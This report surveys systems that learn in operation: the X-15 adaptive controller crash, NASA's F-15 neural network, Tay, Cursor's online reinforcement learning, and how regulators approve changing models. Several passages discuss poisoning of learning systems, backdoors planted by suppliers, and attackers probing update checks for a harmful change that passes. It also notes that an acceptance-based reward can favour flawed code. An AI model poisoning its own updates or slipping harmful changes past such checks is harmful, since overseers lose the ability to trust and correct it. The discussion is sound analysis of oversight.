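Few published records describe an agent that learned while doing real work, and the best-documented agents adjusted a small set of control settings, not a full planning model. Aircraft have tuned their own controls in flight since the late 1950s, and some commercial software now retrains several times a day on what its users do. Autonomous cyber-defence agents still do nearly all their learning in simulators and test networks, and the leading language models ship with frozen weights. Regulators mostly approve a specific tested version, so a system that keeps changing must go back for approval or stay within changes agreed in advance.

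### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and it could climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air for the control surfaces to push against. A controller tuned for thin air would overreact in thick air, so engineers gave one of the three X-15s a controller that tuned itself.

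The X-15's adaptive controller learned only one number for each axis of rotation: the gain, which set how far the control surfaces moved to counter a given rate of rotation. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised the gain until the system began to oscillate slightly, a sign that it was close to instability, then held it at a level that kept the oscillation below a set size. In thinner air the surfaces had less effect, the oscillation weakened, and the controller raised the gain again. This was a very simple kind of online learning, because the controller had no planning model and compared no alternative actions.

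The aircraft made 65 flights with this controller. Its designers didn't need accurate aerodynamic data in advance, and NASA judged it better than the fixed controllers on the other two aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere. But the oscillation was only an indirect sign of the right gain, and the controller couldn't identify what had caused the oscillation to change. Pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise could all drive the gain too low. Slack in the control linkage could hide the oscillation during re-entry, so the gain stayed at its maximum after the air had thickened. On two flights, large commands masked the signal the controller was monitoring, so it raised the gain too far and the pilot briefly lost control of roll.

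On 15 November 1967 the X-15 went out of control at 230,000 feet and close to five times the speed of sound, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight second by second.

| Time after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | A motor in a wing-tip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
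| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports warning lights for his flight computer and instruments |
| 2 min 58 s | Adams takes direct control of the small steering rockets but leaves the adaptive controller on |
| 3 min 54 s | He reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an upside-down dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The adaptive controller starts driving the control surfaces back and forth at full speed |
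| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up |

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the accident and that the loads from the controller's oscillations destroyed the aircraft. NASA (2015) also treats the electrical fault as the initiating event and adds that the oscillation prevented the aircraft from recovering in pitch. Adaptation therefore contributed to the crash without starting it. The controller should have lowered its gain as the air thickened, but it failed to do so in the last 17 seconds.

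People could have prevented the accident at several points. Nobody had tested the motor for high altitude. Ground controllers received erratic data from one minute after release but kept telling Adams that he was in good shape. Barshi and colleagues think an early decision to abort would very likely have saved the flight. They also think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillations if he had switched off the adaptive controller when he took manual control, as the procedure required. His workload was extremely high, which is when a person is most likely to forget such a step.

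*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the X-15 crash as the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Without a count of the crewed vehicles that have carried such a system, the record of only one fatal accident is weak evidence of safety.

Jeb Orr, one of the engineers who reviewed the accident, told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found the oscillation. Describing function analysis, a mathematical method from the early twentieth century, does account for it. NASA kept a controller with fixed gains for its Space Launch System rocket and added a small adaptive part. The adaptive part strengthens the controller's response when the rocket strays too far from its commanded attitude, and weakens it when the adaptive part detects unwanted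 oscillation. In 2013 NASA tested the controller on more than 100 rocket-like trajectories flown by an F/A-18 jet.

### A neural network in an F-15

In 2006, NASA tested a neural network that learned in real time aboard a heavily modified F-15. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues write in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the aim was to help pilots land damaged aircraft. To imitate damage, the engineers froze one of the two stabilators, the moving tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. Pulling back on the stick then produced half the expected pitching force and an unwanted roll.

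The main controller calculated its commands from a simplified model of the undamaged aircraft, and that model never changed. The network added corrections to the commands. It adjusted its weights 80 times a second by the rule

change in W = −G(UB + L|U|W) × 0.0125 s

Here W is the list of weights, U is the error the controller was still correcting, B is the list of inputs to the network, and G sets the speed of learning. The term with L pulls the weights back toward zero so that they don't grow without limit. The network had no information about which part had failed, and it learned to compensate for the wrong model without correcting it.

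The engineers restricted this learning in several ways. The network ignored errors unless they were at least 20% larger than those in fairly aggressive simulated manoeuvres with no fault. Its weights had upper and lower limits. A separate monitor slowed rapid changes in the network's command but let the command drift slowly over a wide range, because a damaged aircraft may need a large permanent correction. If the command stayed at the monitor's limit or crossed an outer boundary, the monitor disconnected the experimental system.

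Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report mixed results in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*. Two pilots flew in close formation and rated the handling on a standard ten-point scale, where low scores are good. The undamaged aircraft scored 2 or 3. With a frozen stabilator and no network, one pilot scored two parts of the task 6 and 5. On a later date, the same pilot repeated the test with the same fault and scored both parts 3. The pilots had learned to handle the damaged aircraft, partly by moving the stick diagonally without realising it.

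Switching on the network did not consistently improve these scores. The pilots generally found pitch control better, but the aircraft now tended to rock from side to side as the pilot mistimed corrections. The pilots' adaptation may also have affected the network's. A diagonal stick movement produces pitch and roll together, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes point out that this correlation could change how the network's weights adjusted. An agent that works alongside people may be learning from behaviour they have already changed to suit it.

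Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* also reports a test that made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, small wings near the nose, responded to the airflow. At the most severe setting, flown without the network, a further 7% loss of gain in the pitch controls would have made the aircraft unstable. The network flew only at slightly milder settings, where it improved the safety margin. But its weights kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred. It also worked only to reduce the controller's error, so it could not increase the margin once the error was small enough.

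The fault and the recovery from it put the control surfaces in unusual positions, which could overload parts of the structure. Bomben and colleagues wanted an onboard monitor to calculate these loads, but the calculation needed more memory than the flight computer had, so they limited the flights to manoeuvres with predicted loads below 70% of the design limit. They later corrected the load calculation with flight data, and note that each correction to an onboard monitor would have required changing and retesting the flight software. The limits on a learning system may therefore also need updates, which engineers have to test.

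### What happened to Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and abusive messages. Two days later Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, apologised in a blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He wrote that a group of users had coordinated an attack on a vulnerability that Microsoft had overlooked.

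The public evidence doesn't establish that Microsoft's chatbot Tay was poisoned, though people often cite it as an example. Users produced some of the offensive messages by telling Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Microsoft never fully disclosed how Tay learned, so the users' messages may have changed its weights, entered a store of phrases for later use, or affected only the conversation in which they appeared. The company also published no before-and-after test to show whether the attack had any lasting effect. Tay does show that hostile users may find a public system within hours, which leaves little time for a person to review what it is learning.

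### What learns in operation now

In 2023, the Alan Turing Institute in London and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed autonomous cyber defence and held 23 interviews with specialists. They defined an autonomous cyber-defence system as one that can harden a network, detect intruders, respond to them and repair the damage without a person directing each task, and they found none in operational use. The specialists wanted such a system to adapt to new threats, but also to keep records that auditors could check and to let operators redirect or stop it.

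The more recent experiments described earlier used simulators and practice networks, and they provide no evidence that such agents now learn on live networks. Military projects may be more advanced than their publications show.

Narrower products do learn on customers' networks. The British company Darktrace, for example, describes its software as continually updating a model of each network's normal activity, and one of its products can block unusual connections without waiting for a person. The software does not learn what its own actions will lead to. Like the traffic monitor that Nelson poisoned, it has to distinguish legitimate changes in traffic from those caused by an intruder.

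The fastest published cycles of retraining come from products that serve many users and can tolerate small mistakes. Cursor, a program for writing software, suggests the programmer's next edit. In a September 2025 blog post, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the company said that its suggestion model handled more than 400 million requests a day and learned from whether users accepted the suggestions. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next took 1.5 to 2 hours, which would allow 12 to 16 versions a day. The post illustrates the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

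0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets more reward by making no suggestion when p is below 25%. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and that users accepted them 28% more often. The reward measures acceptance, so a suggestion with a security flaw gets the same reward as a sound one if the programmer doesn't notice the flaw.

Recommendation systems can update faster still. ByteDance's 2022 paper *Monolith* describes one that trains on users' latest behaviour and updates some of the live model's parameters every few minutes. A bad recommendation usually does little harm, and the company soon learns whether users clicked on it. A robot that breaks something or a network defender that cuts off a hospital can't correct its mistakes as easily.

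Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported in early 2026 that the weights of frontier language models, the most capable on the market, are frozen once companies deploy them. When Anthropic's Claude appears to remember a user, it is consulting stored notes. A 2026 column in Mint says the same of released models. Companies do sell limited ways to change a model. Google lets customers add a small set of trainable weights to its Gemini models without changing the original weights, but the customer starts the training and the model doesn't update itself during use. Google's researchers have also published Titans, a design in which a small memory network updates its own weights whenever something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen.

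### Does learning on the job need weight updates?

Researchers disagree about whether frozen weights are a serious limitation. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in 2025, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed, as Transformer reports. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Patel's website, makes the case for putting what a model learns at work back into its weights.

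The essay argues that language models learn most easily where a company can run thousands of copies of the same task and score each one, as with many programming problems. Nobody can do this for building a business or winning an election, because the result may take years and happens only once. Much of the information about such work appears only after the model is in use. The essay estimates that AI companies use 30% to 50% of their computing to run models for users, and says this work currently does little to improve the models. It also argues that a model can't keep adding each user's experience to its context. Training compresses experience, which may help a model apply a lesson to new cases.

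The opposing case is that a long enough context could do the same job. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, a model might simply keep six months of work in its context. An employee who reads and writes 20,000 words a day would handle 2.5 million words in 125 working days, or roughly 3.3 million tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. Several models can already hold one to two million tokens, so the required length isn't far out of reach, though meetings and images would add a lot. Using that much text well may be harder than storing it. The essay cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models can do worse when they serve longer contexts than they were trained on.

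Others doubt that the question matters much. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI wrote that larger systems would eventually look like human learners without any special method. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that models at roughly their present level would transform society even if they never learned continually. Amodei has said that the problem may be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026.

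Part of the disagreement comes from treating two tasks as one. An agent that has to learn one company's habits can probably do much of this using notes and a long context, as the language-model agents described earlier do. Transferring a skill learned at one company to millions of other users is harder, and weight updates are a more natural way to do it. But they also spread mistakes and the effects of poisoned data to those users, whereas a false note in one customer's memory needn't affect anyone else. Transformer observes that if a model updated itself after every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users might make it forget its original training.

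### What the rules require

The Mint column, by a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, says that evaluating a continually learning model before release can show only what it could do on the day of the test. Limits based on a model's size could also miss dangerous abilities. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, but a small model that kept learning might gain such abilities while staying well below that figure.

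The AI Act (2024) directly addresses learning in operation, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include certain AI used in hiring and in running critical infrastructure, and AI in some products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A hiring program that learned from its own past selections could create one. The wording fits bias better than it fits a poisoned robot that falls and then learns from its falls, although the article also requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust. It separately calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning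 of training data and of pretrained components. It leaves the choice of measures to technical standards and the developer.

Under Article 43, a high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider specified it before the first assessment and described it in the technical documents. The provider must also explain how the system will keep complying with the Act as it changes. The Act therefore allows online learning in high-risk systems, but it gives no formula for how wide the specified range of changes may be.

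These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had taken effect on 27 July. The new law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed procedure for approving changes in advance. Congress gave it explicit power in 2022 to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The FDA's final guidance on AI devices, issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, divides the plan into three parts:

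- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

Suppose a company sells software that detects an irregular heartbeat. Its plan might allow retraining on recordings from new models of heart monitor if each version still detects at least 95% of irregular heartbeats in a protected set of test recordings and raises no more false alarms than before. A version that met these conditions could go to hospitals without a new application. Adding the diagnosis of heart failure would fall outside the plan. The guidance covers changes made automatically by software as well as those made by people, and it allows versions to differ between hospitals. A plan could in principle permit online learning, but the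 manufacturer would have to specify and test the permitted changes closely enough to satisfy the FDA.

The US Defense Department takes a stricter approach to weapons. The 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires further testing when a weapon changes after its initial operational tests, to confirm that its safety features still work. Testers rerun earlier tests on the changed software and look for new ways the system could behave. On a plain reading, a weapon that updated its targeting model during a mission would need testing again before anyone used the new version. The directive doesn't apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it wouldn't govern a cyber-defence agent like the one in the NATO design, even if it protected an armed vehicle.

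The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers models that finish learning before approval and stay frozen in service. It excludes learning in operation, so it gives manufacturers no agreed method for showing that an airliner's model would be safe if it kept learning.

### Approving versions or approving a process

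An authority can approve each new version, or it can approve a process that produces new versions within stated limits.

| | Approving each version | Approving a bounded update process |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority examines | One finished model | The data rules, tests, limits and means of reversal |
| Delay before an update takes effect | As long as the new tests and review take | As long as the automatic checks take |
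| How it can fail | A known fault stays in use while a repair waits for approval | A harmful update passes the checks and nobody looks at it |

The more updates a company tests, the more harmful ones it is likely to let through. Suppose one update in ten is harmful and the tests wrongly pass 2% of the harmful ones. A company that released four versions a year would let a harmful one through about once in 125 years. At the same rates, a company that produced 12 versions a day would let through almost nine a year. Small, frequent updates are probably less harmful on average than large, rare ones, so the true gap may be narrower. But a process that approves thousands of versions needs much more accurate tests than one that approves a few, or a reliable way to detect and reverse its mistakes. An attacker also gets thousands of chances to find a harmful change that passes.

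To stop slow drift, the limits must restrict how far each version can differ from the approved version, not just from the previous one. They must also cover behaviour that matters. In the heartbeat example, a version could keep its overall detection rate at 95% while getting much worse for patients with an uncommon condition.

Approving an update process, rather than each new version, is easiest to justify when the part that learns is small. Engineers can test a controller across the whole permitted range of a single gain, and they could at least sample the range of the eight coefficients in Ward and colleagues' ground robot. They can't do this for a network with millions of weights. An authority could therefore approve a process for updating the small part, so that the agent can respond within seconds, and require approval of each new version of the large network.

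The column in Mint proposes relying more on liability. It compares the developer of a model to an electricity company, which is responsible for the supply only as far as the customer's meter. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive continual learning. Beyond that point, whoever deploys the model would be strictly liable for any harm, however careful they had been. This would give deployers a strong reason to restrict what their agents learn. But deployers would bear much of the cost even though they know less about the model than its developer does. A hospital or law firm can't easily tell whether an update has weakened a safeguard or whether the supplier planted a backdoor. Compensation is also a poor substitute for prevention when the harm is a death or a stolen secret.

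Agents that learn by writing notes are also difficult for any of these schemes to regulate, because the company can truthfully say that the language model has not changed since it was tested. But the AI Act regulates whole systems, and its recitals describe adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use. That description could well include an agent that writes notes. If so, the provider of a high-risk agent would have to specify in advance what the agent may write to its memory and which decisions those notes may influence.
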